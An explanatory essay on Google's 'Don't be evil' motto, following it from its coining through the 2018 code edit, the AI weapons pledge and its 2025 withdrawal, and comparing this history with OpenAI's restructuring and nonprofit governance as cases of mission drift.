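# Google's "Don't be evil" as a precedent for mission drift at AI labs

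## What did Google promise, and what happened to the words?

Google adopted "Don't be evil" as an informal motto around 2000 and presented it to investors when it went public in 2004. Critics of AI companies now cite it as a precedent. They compare what became of the phrase to the restructuring of OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, and to safety pledges that AI labs have since weakened.

The charge in each case is mission drift, an organisation's gradual move away from its declared purpose, whether or not the declared words change. Because a company can abandon its purpose while keeping its motto, or drop the motto and carry on as before, a fair test requires separate checks of the words, the rules that decide who can change or enforce them, and what the company did. Google's words are easy to trace because the company published them and web archives kept dated copies, but commentators still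 often get them wrong.

### Where the motto came from

Accounts differ on which of two Google engineers coined the phrase. Marissa Mayer, an early employee who later ran Yahoo, credited Amit Patel, her cubicle-mate in 1999. The Week's *The stories behind 3 great business mantras* says Google was then hiring its first salespeople, and the engineers feared pressure to move certain clients up the search results or build products they did not want to build. Patel left his objection in the conference room where the sales staff met clients. Other accounts credit Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, who proposed the phrase at a meeting on company values. Livingston (2007) dates that meeting to 2000 in *Paul Buchheit*, a chapter of her interviews with company founders, while James Gleick's *Sign at Google* (New York Review, 2011) dates it to 2001.

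Both stories may be true. Barry Popik's *“Don’t be evil” (Google motto)* collects passages from several histories of the company. In one, by Randall Stross, Patel wrote the words on the whiteboard first and Buchheit later suggested adding them to a list of values. Buchheit told the journalist Steven Levy that the phrase "popped into my mind", but he may have been unconsciously remembering Patel's whiteboard.

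The accounts agree more closely on what the phrase meant. Buchheit called it "a bit of a jab" at competitors who sold places in their search results and whose users did not realise they were looking at advertisements. Patel's worry about the sales team was similar. Gleick adds that many employees also took it to mean "Don't be like Microsoft", then the industry's dominant and most feared company.

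The phrase was deliberately broad. Patel recalled that he and others at the values meeting disliked having a list of specific rules, and Buchheit offered three words to cover everything. Buchheit also said he wanted something that would be "hard to take out" once it was in. A colleague, Stacy Sullivan, found the phrase too negative and asked for "Do the right thing" instead, but Buchheit and Patel refused. Gleick lists another contender from the same discussions, "Google will strive to honor all its commitments", which outsiders could have checked far more easily.

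Nobody wrote down what counted as evil. Eric Schmidt, then the chief executive, said in 2002 that "Evil is what Sergey says is evil", meaning Sergey Brin, who founded the company with Larry Page. Schmidt was presumably half joking, but no one outside the company had any say in the definition.

The phrase also entered Google's code of conduct, a set of rules for employees and directors that the company can rewrite itself. At the start of an early published version, Google called "Don't be evil" "our informal corporate motto". It wrote that employees mostly applied the motto to how they served users, then extended it to "all aspects of our lives as Google employees". So almost from the start, the motto had both a narrow meaning, about search and advertising, and a much wider one.

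### The 2004 letter to investors

In 2004, Page and Brin included the motto in their *Founders' IPO Letter*, part of the registration statement for Google's initial public offering (IPO). The letter begins, "Google is not a conventional company. We do not intend to become one."

"Don't be evil" is the heading of a short passage in the letter that opens with an argument about returns. Page and Brin wrote that they would be better served in the long term, "as shareholders and in all other ways", by a company that does good in the world, even at the cost of some short-term gains. This is a prediction that doing good will also serve shareholders if they wait long enough, not a promise to put the public ahead of them. Elsewhere in the letter, the founders accept that their "duty is to advance our shareholders' interests". The wait might be a few years, since they usually expected projects to show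 some benefit within a year or two and tried to plan over three to five years. The argument does not cover a case in which doing good costs the company money permanently.

The rest of the passage makes concrete claims, most of which an outsider could check. The founders wrote that Google's search results were "unbiased and objective", and that the company took no payment for them, nor for including a site or updating its entry more often. It showed advertisements but labelled them clearly. Page and Brin compared this to a well-run newspaper, where advertisers' payments do not influence the articles. These claims address the worry that Patel had written on the whiteboard.

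The founders don't mention military contracts or censorship in the passage. They address privacy under the next heading, where they acknowledge complaints about Gmail's targeted advertising and reply that they believe Gmail protects its users. A critic who treats the 2004 motto as a pledge about weapons is therefore reading more into it than the letter states. That reading is somewhat understandable, because "good things for the world" is a broad phrase and Google encouraged employees in its code of conduct to interpret the motto broadly.

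Page and Brin did offer investors a mechanism to go with the words: dual-class shares, which give one class of stock more votes than another so that founders can keep control after selling stock. The Class A shares offered to the public carried one vote each, while the Class B shares that many existing shareholders held carried ten. If a tenth of a company's shares are Class B and the rest are Class A, the Class B holders control the company because they have ten votes for every nine held by the other owners.

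After the offering, Page, Brin and Schmidt would hold 37.6% of the votes, and the executive team and directors as a group would hold 61.4%. According to the letter, new investors would share fully in Google's economic future but would have "little ability to influence its strategic decisions". The founders expected their control to grow as shares changed hands.

They defended the dual-class structure partly by pointing to newspaper companies, including The New York Times Company and The Washington Post Company, whose similar structures had let them concentrate on serious news despite uneven quarterly results. They also wrote that Google had "a responsibility to the world" and that the dual-class structure "helps ensure that this responsibility is met".

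That protection shields managers from outside shareholders who might give up the company's purpose for better quarterly earnings, but it does nothing to hold the managers to that purpose. The letter touches on this problem when it concedes that some investors may expect insiders to use their control for their own benefit. It responds that the founders and the board had thought about the matter carefully. As long as insiders kept most of the votes and stayed together, outside investors could not vote through a change of purpose, so any change required the people who had made the promise to agree to it, or at least not to resist.

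### Alphabet's code in 2015

In October 2015 Google became a subsidiary of a new holding company, Alphabet, which published its own code of conduct. Basu (2015) reported in *Time* that Alphabet had "dropped" the "Don't be evil" mantra. Fortune (2015) also noted that the phrase was missing, but called the new code's first sentence "a close approximation" of it.

*Fortune*'s description is the better one. Alphabet's sentence told employees to "do the right thing", which it explained as "follow the law, act honorably, and treat each other with respect". Google's own code already contained nearly the same words. The preface to the April 2012 version, which Popik reproduces, explains that "Don't be evil" is partly about serving users and partly about "doing the right thing more generally", which it spells out as "following the law, acting honorably and treating each other with respect". Whoever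 drafted Alphabet's code appears to have copied that explanation and dropped "Don't be evil".

The omission still gives the critics some support. Alphabet left out the half of the explanation about users, which covered unbiased access to information, attention to their needs, and the best products Google could make. That half still carried some of the content of the 2004 letter. The sentence Alphabet kept would suit almost any employer, and its wording is what Sullivan had asked for at the start and failed to get.

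Nobody deleted the motto in 2015, although "dropped" suggests that someone did. Alphabet wrote a new document without it, while Google's staff kept their own code, which had the motto in its opening line for another two and a half years. Alphabet's current *Code of Conduct* instructs anyone who works for a subsidiary to follow that employer's code.

### The 2018 edit and the code today

Google changed its own code of conduct in the spring of 2018. Kate Conger, a reporter for the technology site Gizmodo, found the edit in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Her article, *Google Removes 'Don't Be Evil' Clause From Its Code of Conduct* (Conger, 2018), dated the edit to late April or early May. Quartz then printed both versions of the preface in full, archived on 21 April and 4 May.

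| Part of the code | Archived 21 April 2018 | Archived 4 May 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening paragraph | Begins with "Don't be evil" and explains it | Gone |
| What the code puts into practice | "Don't be evil" | "Google's values" |
| What Google's success rests on | "Trust and mutual respect among employees and users" | "Respect for our users, for the opportunity, and for each other" |
| What employees should read and follow | The code | The code "and Google's values" |
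| Last line | "And remember… don't be evil" | The same |

Most of the remaining text is identical. Search Engine Journal treated the change from "trust" to "respect" as significant and linked it to the Me Too movement, but that link is a guess. The change in the second row of the table matters more. Until April, the code described itself as one of the ways Google put "Don't be evil" into practice, which made the motto the reason for the rules. From May, "Google's values" replaced the motto in that role, and the preface does not list those values.

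The deleted paragraph also explained what the motto meant, including the line about unbiased access to information, and the present code has no equivalent. Although the motto no longer opens the code, Google has kept the most specific commitment from the 2004 passage, at least on paper. *Ten things we know to be true*, a statement of company philosophy on Google's website, still says that placement in search results "is never sold to anyone" and that advertising is clearly marked. Google also invites readers there to "hold us to that".

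Google did not explain the edit at the time and declined to comment when Quartz reported it. BetaNews' *Google quietly relegates 'Don't be evil' from its Code of Conduct* (2018) pointed out that the revised code still gave 5 April 2018 as its last update, although the copy archived on 21 April has the old preface. Google may have approved the new text on 5 April and posted it weeks later, or it may have changed the page without updating the date.

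Some journalists suggested their own reason for the edit. Cuthbertson (2018), in *Google quietly removes ‘don’t be evil’ preface from code of conduct*, noted that employees had resigned that same month over Project Maven, Google's artificial intelligence work for the Pentagon. Tom's Hardware's *This Is The End Of Google's 'Don't Be Evil' Mantra* presented the edit as following from the staff protest. The only link between the two events in these reports is their timing.

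Tom's Hardware also wrote, falsely, that Google had "eliminated all mentions" of the phrase from the code, and many people remember the story that way. Gizmodo reported that the phrase survived in the code's last line, as Common Dreams (2018) noted when it quoted that report. A headline about Google removing the clause probably added to the confusion.

Buchheit's words are still in Google's code of conduct. The version in force as of July 2026 is dated 17 January 2024, and it ends by telling employees to remember not to be evil and to speak up if they see something they think isn't right. The copy Google filed in the German parliament's lobby register has the same date and ending.

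The motto used to open Google's code of conduct, followed by a paragraph explaining it. Now it appears once, undefined, in a closing reminder to report problems. Employees can lose their jobs for breaking the code, but its reporting channels are for people who work at Google, and it gives users and shareholders no procedure for invoking the motto against the company. Google didn't need the agreement of employees, users or shareholders to rewrite the preface. It didn't announce the change, and the public learned of it because a reporter compared two archived copies.

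## Did the motto change what Google did?

Even without an enforcement procedure, a motto can influence a company if people can embarrass it into keeping its word. Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator, expected this to happen at Google. In *Be Good* (2008), he argued that small companies have to charm their customers, while large ones can mistreat them and get away with it until conditions change. He thought "Don't be evil" might keep Google from doing that. He wrote that any company could adopt the phrase, but "people will hold you to it."

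Graham also explained why some of those people would have power. The best programmers can work anywhere and tend to be idealistic, so a company that behaves well finds it easier to hire them. If he is right, the motto should restrain Google when the employees who object are hard to replace, and do much less when they are easy to replace. Google's record fits this prediction fairly well.

### Advertising, the foundation and China

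The most direct evidence that the motto changed a decision is a story Eric Schmidt told on an NPR quiz show in 2013. When Page and Brin first recommended the motto to him, he thought it "the stupidest rule ever". He changed his mind after an engineer invoked it in a meeting to object to a planned advertising product, which Google eventually cancelled. This is only one case, and a Google executive recounted it years later, but it is the kind of case the motto's inventors had in mind.

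Chris Hoofnagle, who directed the information privacy programs at Berkeley's law school, doubted that Google deserved much credit for its advertising practices. In a 2009 article in the journal *First Monday*, he traced the motto to Google's separation of advertisements from search results. He pointed out that the law already required search engines to make that separation clear, so Google was doing nothing remarkable. He called the talk of evil an "albatross" and advised the company to drop it. His objection works for labelling, but the founders had also promised not to sell places in the results, though the labelling requirement would have allowed Google to sell them.

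In the 2004 letter, the founders also said they intended to contribute employee time and about 1% of Google's equity and profits "in some form" to a foundation. Google created a philanthropic arm, Google.org, but kept it inside the company instead of setting it up as an independent charity. Google could therefore decide what counted towards the 1%, and no outside body had a clear right to demand it.

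China was a harder test. Google opened a censored search service there in 2006, then stopped censoring results in 2010 and largely left the market. It announced the change after a cyberattack it traced to China, so the motto was at most one of its reasons. Kuria (2017), in *Paul Buchheit on Lessons Learned from Investing in 200+ Startups*, asked the motto's co-inventor whether Google had stayed true to it. Buchheit replied that the company had "done about as well as an organization of their size can do". He gave China as a debatable example of a mistake. Google had cooperated with the government, but its departure left people in China without Google. He asked, "Which is the greater evil?" and said it was hard to tell.

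Buchheit is sympathetic to the motto, but even he could not work out, years later, which choice it favoured. It therefore can't have given Google's managers much guidance at the time.

### Project Maven and the dismissed petitioners

Google employees used the motto to much greater effect in 2018, when they opposed a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The founders hadn't mentioned this kind of contract in 2004. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the analysis as part of the military's targeting work. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against Google's involvement, according to The Next Web. They cited "Don't be evil" as one of the things that set Google apart from other contractors. By mid-May, Fortune's *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (2018)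 had covered reports that some had quit.

Google's leaders at first defended the contract, then announced in June that they would not renew it. This reversal is the best evidence for Graham's prediction. The employees might well have protested without a motto, and managers probably worried more about losing engineers than about the wording of the code. But the motto gave thousands of people a shared standard that Google itself had taught them.

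The protest also hurt Google's reputation at the Pentagon. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some defence officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the 2018 contract.

Employees had less success the following year. Several circulated a petition asking Google to pledge publicly not to work with US Customs and Border Protection. Google fired four workers in 2019, accusing them of "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies. The workers denied the accusation. In May 2021 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, wrote that Google had "arguably violated" that law by firing them.

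Three of the four sued in November 2021, arguing that the motto was a term of their employment contracts. Their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, reasoned that "Don't be evil" must mean something, since Google told employees it could fire them for failing to follow it, and that juries interpret vague contract terms all the time. The workers argued that they had followed the motto by opposing the border agency's contracts, and that Google had punished them for it. In the code's last line, which had survived the 2018 edit, Google also told employees to speak up about anything they thought wasn't right.

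Google settled in 2022 on undisclosed terms. No court has ruled on the workers' argument that "Don't be evil" bound the company as well as its staff.

### The AI Principles

Google replaced the motto's vagueness with something more specific in June 2018, days after promising to let Maven lapse. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, published a set of AI Principles with a section headed "Applications we will not pursue". EFF, a digital rights group, lists the four kinds of application that Google ruled out:

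- weapons
- surveillance
- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google ruled out weapons only if their "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance only if it was "violating internationally accepted norms". That left room for a good deal of military work, including office software and logistics. Still, an outsider could check a contract against Google's list, which nobody could do with "Don't be evil".

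The list seems to have had some effect. Later in 2018 Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) credits the principles for that decision. Google did cite them, but it also said it lacked some of the government certifications the work required.

Google then took other contracts while the principles were in force. The Next Web notes that one was a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud programme. Another was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021 to provide cloud services to public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that neither company could shut the services down or deny them to particular government entities. Google has said that the work is not aimed at secret or especially sensitive military uses connected with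 weapons or intelligence. But if Google signed away its right to refuse those customers, it has little means of enforcing its own principles.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed all four prohibitions. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave their reasons in a blog post. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that they cited global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. They did not mention the promises Google was withdrawing. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the agency to the post.

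Their argument supports working with democratic governments, which the 2018 list already allowed. It doesn't explain why Google needed to be free to build surveillance tools that violate international norms. Alex Turner, a research scientist who later resigned from DeepMind, similarly argues that even if democracies need military AI, a company can still choose which uses to sell it for.

Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner reports that Hassabis told staff the principles had not changed. Turner replies that a principle should bind people beforehand, so that they can't argue their way out of it when the benefits look large. A contract can plainly breach a ban on certain weapons, but if the company only has to weigh benefits against harms, it can nearly always report that the contract passed.

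Several advocacy groups objected when Google withdrew its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) urged Google to honour its earlier commitments. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* cited the reversal as proof that voluntary guidelines are no substitute for enforceable law. The group said it didn't know how far Google had followed the old principles, but noted that workers "were at least able to cite them" when they objected to a project. EFF wrote that Google had abandoned its old motto, which was not quite true. The motto was still in the last line of the code of conduct, but it did not stop Google from withdrawing the pledge.

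### The 2026 Pentagon contract

Google went further into defence work the next year. By spring 2026 the Pentagon was already using Gemini, Google's main AI model, on unclassified systems. On 27 April the company agreed to let the Pentagon use it for classified work too, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). More than 600 employees had just signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse.

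The known terms of Google's Pentagon deal come from The Information, a technology news site. *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (Shah, 2026) relayed them for Reuters, which could not verify them. Under the reported terms, the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". Both parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human control. However, Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety settings on request. The War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, has since confirmed that Google is one of eight companies supplying AI to its classified networks for "lawful operational use".

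The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* cites legal experts who consider the contract's safeguards non-binding, because Google has no right to stop the government from ignoring them. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) is therefore too generous to Google when it reports that the contract "bars" the two sensitive uses.

The contract would not necessarily have breached the 2018 principles, because a general-purpose model that summarises documents on a classified network is not a weapon whose principal purpose is to injure people. But some users of those networks plan missions and select targets, and Google may never learn which of these tasks its model is used for. Turner asks how the company can weigh benefits against harms when it can't see how the model is used.

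Google publicly defended the contract, saying it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). Refusing would have been risky, since the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for rejecting similar terms.

Google could still turn down weapons work a year after deleting its pledge. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although it had been among the successful entrants. It officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Turner, otherwise a harsh critic of the company, accepts this as a sign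 that its review process sometimes affects decisions. The public learned of the review only because journalists obtained the records.

Employees again appealed to the motto. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, wrote that the classified contract "violates 'don't be evil' quite clearly on many levels". Some employees resigned. Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026) reports that René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, left in June with a farewell note that also criticised Google's retreat from its climate goals. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned in October. She told Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people.

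None of this has made Google give up the contract, partly because employees have less leverage than in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff, and that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. The open letter eventually reached about a thousand signatures, a quarter of the Maven total. Rival companies had also accepted similar terms, so dissatisfied engineers had fewer places to go and Google could point to its rivals.

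Turner had foreseen this problem and tried to get around it. He thought Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit but would care about losing a star, so he focused on Jeff Dean, its chief scientist. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body, which Hassabis referred to policy staff. Turner never received an evaluation of the proposal, and Google signed the contract. Dean left Google a few months later, though Turner notes that nothing public connects his departure to the contract.

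Set side by side, the dates show how little the motto's place in the code reveals about Google's military work.

| Period | Motto in Google's code | Pledge against AI weapons | Military and government work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until spring 2018 | First and last lines | None | Works on Project Maven |
| June 2018 to February 2025 | Last line | In force | Lets Maven lapse and drops a $10 billion bid, but takes Nimbus and other cloud contracts |
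| Since February 2025 | Last line | Withdrawn | Leaves the drone contest, but signs the classified contract |

Google took on Maven while its code of conduct still opened with "Don't be evil." It promised not to build AI weapons only after cutting the phrase from the opening, and it withdrew that promise while the phrase still appeared at the end. Critics who date Google's decline from the 2018 edit therefore have the order wrong. The weapons pledge is a better guide to what Google did than the motto, though Nimbus and the drone contest show that it is imperfect.

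### Who made these decisions?

Page and Brin told investors in 2004 that their extra votes would help Google meet its responsibility to the world. They still held those votes in April 2012, when their *2011 Founders' Letter* announced a new class of non-voting shares. Google could use these shares to pay employees and buy companies without diluting the founders' control. The plan needed shareholders' approval, but David Drummond, the chief legal officer, expected it to pass because Page, Brin and Schmidt supported it and held a majority of the votes.

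Page and Brin have kept control since. According to Alphabet's annual report for 2024, they still held slightly more than half of the votes. Outside shareholders therefore could not have outvoted them when Google rewrote its code in 2018 or when it dropped the weapons pledge in 2025. Investors may have had influence in other ways, since managers care about the share price and most of them own stock. After Page and Brin gave up their executive jobs in 2019, Pichai and his colleagues made the decisions, but the founders still had the votes to replace the board.

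The founders wrote in 2012 that their share structure would insulate Google from short-term pressures, "whatever the source". Pressure from employees had most visibly held Google to its motto, and the new shares gave them a stake in the company but no voting rights.

DeepMind's leaders tried to get a firmer arrangement. By Turner's account, they sold their company to Google in 2014 on the promise that it would never use their AI for military purposes. Hassabis later sought a separate legal structure for DeepMind under a semi-independent board, which might have put such decisions outside Google management's control. Pichai refused. Hassabis came to believe that such a board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that he could do more good by having a say in Google's decisions. In February 2025, he co-wrote the post announcing the new principles.

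## How closely does OpenAI's restructuring match?

Writers who compare OpenAI to Google usually describe a pattern in the technology industry. In *OpenAI Is Shattering Big Tech's Promises of a Better World*, Olson (2024) argued that a lofty mission helps a young company attract engineers and win over journalists, investors and regulators, until growth and profit eclipse the mission. Olson's first example was Google and its motto. For OpenAI, Olson cited a 2016 email in which co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that the company only needed to be open about its research early on, "for recruitment purposes".

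The argument works even if the founders were sincere. A company with no profits gives up little by adopting a mission, and the mission attracts people who might otherwise work elsewhere. Once the company has staff, users and investors, keeping the mission requires larger sacrifices and brings fewer benefits. Some former employees think this happened at OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, said in court papers quoted by the AI industry newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI had used its statement of principles as a "smokescreen" to attract and keep idealistic staff.

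Splice Today's *OpenAI’s “Don’t Be Evil” Moment Has Arrived* (2026) adds that the stakes are higher this time because Google influenced what people found, whereas OpenAI's systems may advise doctors and judges before they decide. But the essay wrongly claims that Google deleted its motto in 2018 and that OpenAI is "answerable only to investors". The motto is still in the last line of Google's code of conduct, and a charity appoints OpenAI's board.

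### An alternative to Google

OpenAI's founders had Google in mind from the start. In a 2015 email, Sam Altman, now the chief executive, wrote that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned DeepMind, then the leading AI company. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, quotes the email. According to the letter, the founders did not want a business that answered to shareholders to build such a powerful technology.

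Altman's email doesn't mention Google's motto, so it isn't evidence that he thought the motto had failed. He proposed something firmer than a motto, a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world. He also wanted its staff to receive "startup-like compensation if it works", so the mission and the money were in tension from the beginning.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit later that year. A nonprofit must legally use its assets for its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can enforce that purpose in court. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

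Donors gave about $130 million, far too little to train large AI models, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for early backers, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Investors also signed agreements that put the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, ahead of their returns. The nonprofit alone would govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In May 2023 Altman told Congress that this structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission.

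### The board fires Altman

Six months later the nonprofit's board used its control to fire Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". He was back within days. Legal scholars have explained his return as a case of amoral drift, in which investors, staff and markets pull a company with a social mission back towards profit.

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who coined the term, were thinking of companies with many small shareholders. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a responsible company and plans to make it more profitable by behaving worse. A shareholder may dislike the plan, but he knows his few shares won't decide the outcome, so he doesn't feel responsible and sells. Managers who see this coming abandon costly commitments before a bidder can replace them. Even without a bidder, managers may do this because they wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise profit.

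OpenAI had no such shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the pressure came instead from "superstakeholders", meaning indispensable employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity. Microsoft had invested billions and supplied the computers OpenAI depended on.

When the board fired Altman, outside investors backed away from a planned purchase of employees' shares. Staff threatened to resign en masse, and Microsoft promised jobs to all of them. The directors had the legal right to refuse to reinstate Altman, but they might have been left in charge of a company with almost no staff. They reinstated him, and most of those who had fired him left the board. The share sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

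The chapter presents this account as partly speculation. Employees may also have backed Altman out of loyalty, or because the board barely explained itself. Since both loyalty and money gave them reason to back him, nobody can tell from this episode how much the money mattered.

Still, it complicates the comparison with Google, where employees did the most to hold the company to its motto. Google's staff owned shares too, but giving up one Pentagon contract would hardly have changed their value. OpenAI's staff stood to lose a fortune, and they sided against the directors whose legal duty was to the mission. Paul Graham's theory that good programmers keep a company honest probably depends on how much money they would lose by doing so.

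### The plan to end nonprofit control

After the firing, investors reportedly began asking OpenAI to give up its unusual structure. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion that would become debt if OpenAI did not convert to a more conventional company. That December OpenAI announced that its business would become a public benefit corporation with full control of its own operations. The nonprofit would keep some shares and run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education.

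A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Its directors must weigh that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. They have wide discretion in doing so, and only shareholders can sue them over how they use it. Under the December plan, the attorneys general would therefore have lost the power to enforce OpenAI's purpose over its main business on the public's behalf.

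OpenAI defended the restructuring by saying it needed capital. In a letter to employees published by OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that serving everyone who wanted to use its AI required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. He thought the profit cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there were many strong competitors. He also argued that the nonprofit would have more money if the company became more valuable.

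Critics replied that no sum could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. A former employee, speaking to Obsolete, asked at what price a charity that exists to make nuclear technology benefit humanity should sell its stake if it held a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project in 1943. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, could not see any amount of money that would help OpenAI's nonprofit pursue its mission better.

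OpenAI retreated in May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It credited discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice also attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. But ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused a group of nonprofits and labour leaders of "serious misconceptions" about the company's plans.

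OpenAI did need capital, but that only weakly justifies its original plan. It completed its recapitalisation in October 2025 with the nonprofit in control, and two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment. Investors evidently wanted the profit cap removed but would accept a charity choosing the board.

### Who owns OpenAI, and who controls it?

The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26% of the new company when the deal closed. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts Microsoft's share at roughly 27% and says investors and current and former employees hold the other 47%. The Foundation appoints every director through a special class of stock called Class N. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% and still control the board. Reports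 have often confused ownership with control. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), for example, says the Foundation had given up "74% control".

Google's founders also separated voting control from ownership, but they kept that control for themselves. At OpenAI, the equivalent control belongs to a charity whose directors have a legal duty to its mission.

The attorneys general made their approval depend on a long list of commitments. The agreement signed by the California Department of Justice (2025) includes these:

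- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, and within a year at least one more Foundation director must stay off its board.
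- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission every year.

Not For Private Gain, the coalition behind the open letter, called the outcome "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the December plan in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It considered the Foundation's power over safety decisions the most important gain. The main losses were the profit cap and the promise that the nonprofit would govern AGI.

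The coalition also identified weaknesses in the Foundation's control. All but one of its directors initially sat on the company's board as well, so they were overseeing themselves. Other shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. With the October 2025 holdings, this would require about nine-tenths of the shares outside the Foundation. The mission takes priority only on safety and security issues, which leaves out subjects such as lobbying.

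The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI. According to the Foundation, he joined the safety committee and will be only an observer on the company's board. The coalition had asked for this kind of appointment, although he must recuse himself from OpenAI matters in his other job as a government adviser on AI standards.

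It is harder to say whether the Foundation got a fair price. It gave up its claim to all profits above the cap, and the coalition could not value that claim because OpenAI had not disclosed the cap's details. In return, the Foundation received its shares and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The coalition worried that the warrant would reward the Foundation for favouring speed over caution.

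The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), reported that the Foundation held interests worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. It gave away about $41 million that year, but most of the year had passed before the recapitalisation, so that figure is a poor guide to its future giving. The Foundation promised to spend $25 billion on health and AI resilience without giving a timetable, whereas Google at least specified a percentage in its 2004 foundation pledge.

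### The missing word "safely"

Critics have paid particular attention to the mission statements in OpenAI's tax returns. US charities describe their mission each year on the public Form 990. Gioino collected OpenAI's nine forms, which contain six versions of the statement.

| Tax year | Mission | Safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity, and share plans openly | Help the world build "safe AI technology" | Included |
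| 2018–2020 | Nearly the same, without the promise to share plans | The same | Included |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | "Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Included |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | The same | Included |
| 2024 | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Not mentioned | Gone |

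Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the last change. In an essay published by Claims Journal, he took it as an explicit signal that OpenAI now puts profit above safety. OpenAI, quoted by Gioino, said it had rephrased the mission "to serve the same goal" and still planned to pursue it mainly by building "safe AGI".

The loss of "safely" is weaker evidence of mission drift than it looks. The word appeared only in the tax forms for 2022 and 2023, though earlier forms did mention safe AI. More importantly, the new sentence was already in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which sets the nonprofit's legal purpose. Not For Private Gain quoted it from there in April 2025, months before the tax form became public. OpenAI appears to have replaced a longer description with words that already bound it. Ebrahim is right that a mission with no mention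 of safety is harder to enforce, but the attorneys general put safety into the company's rules separately.

The removal of the phrase about financial return is more revealing. OpenAI had used the phrase since its founding announcement and could hardly keep it after selling investors uncapped shares.

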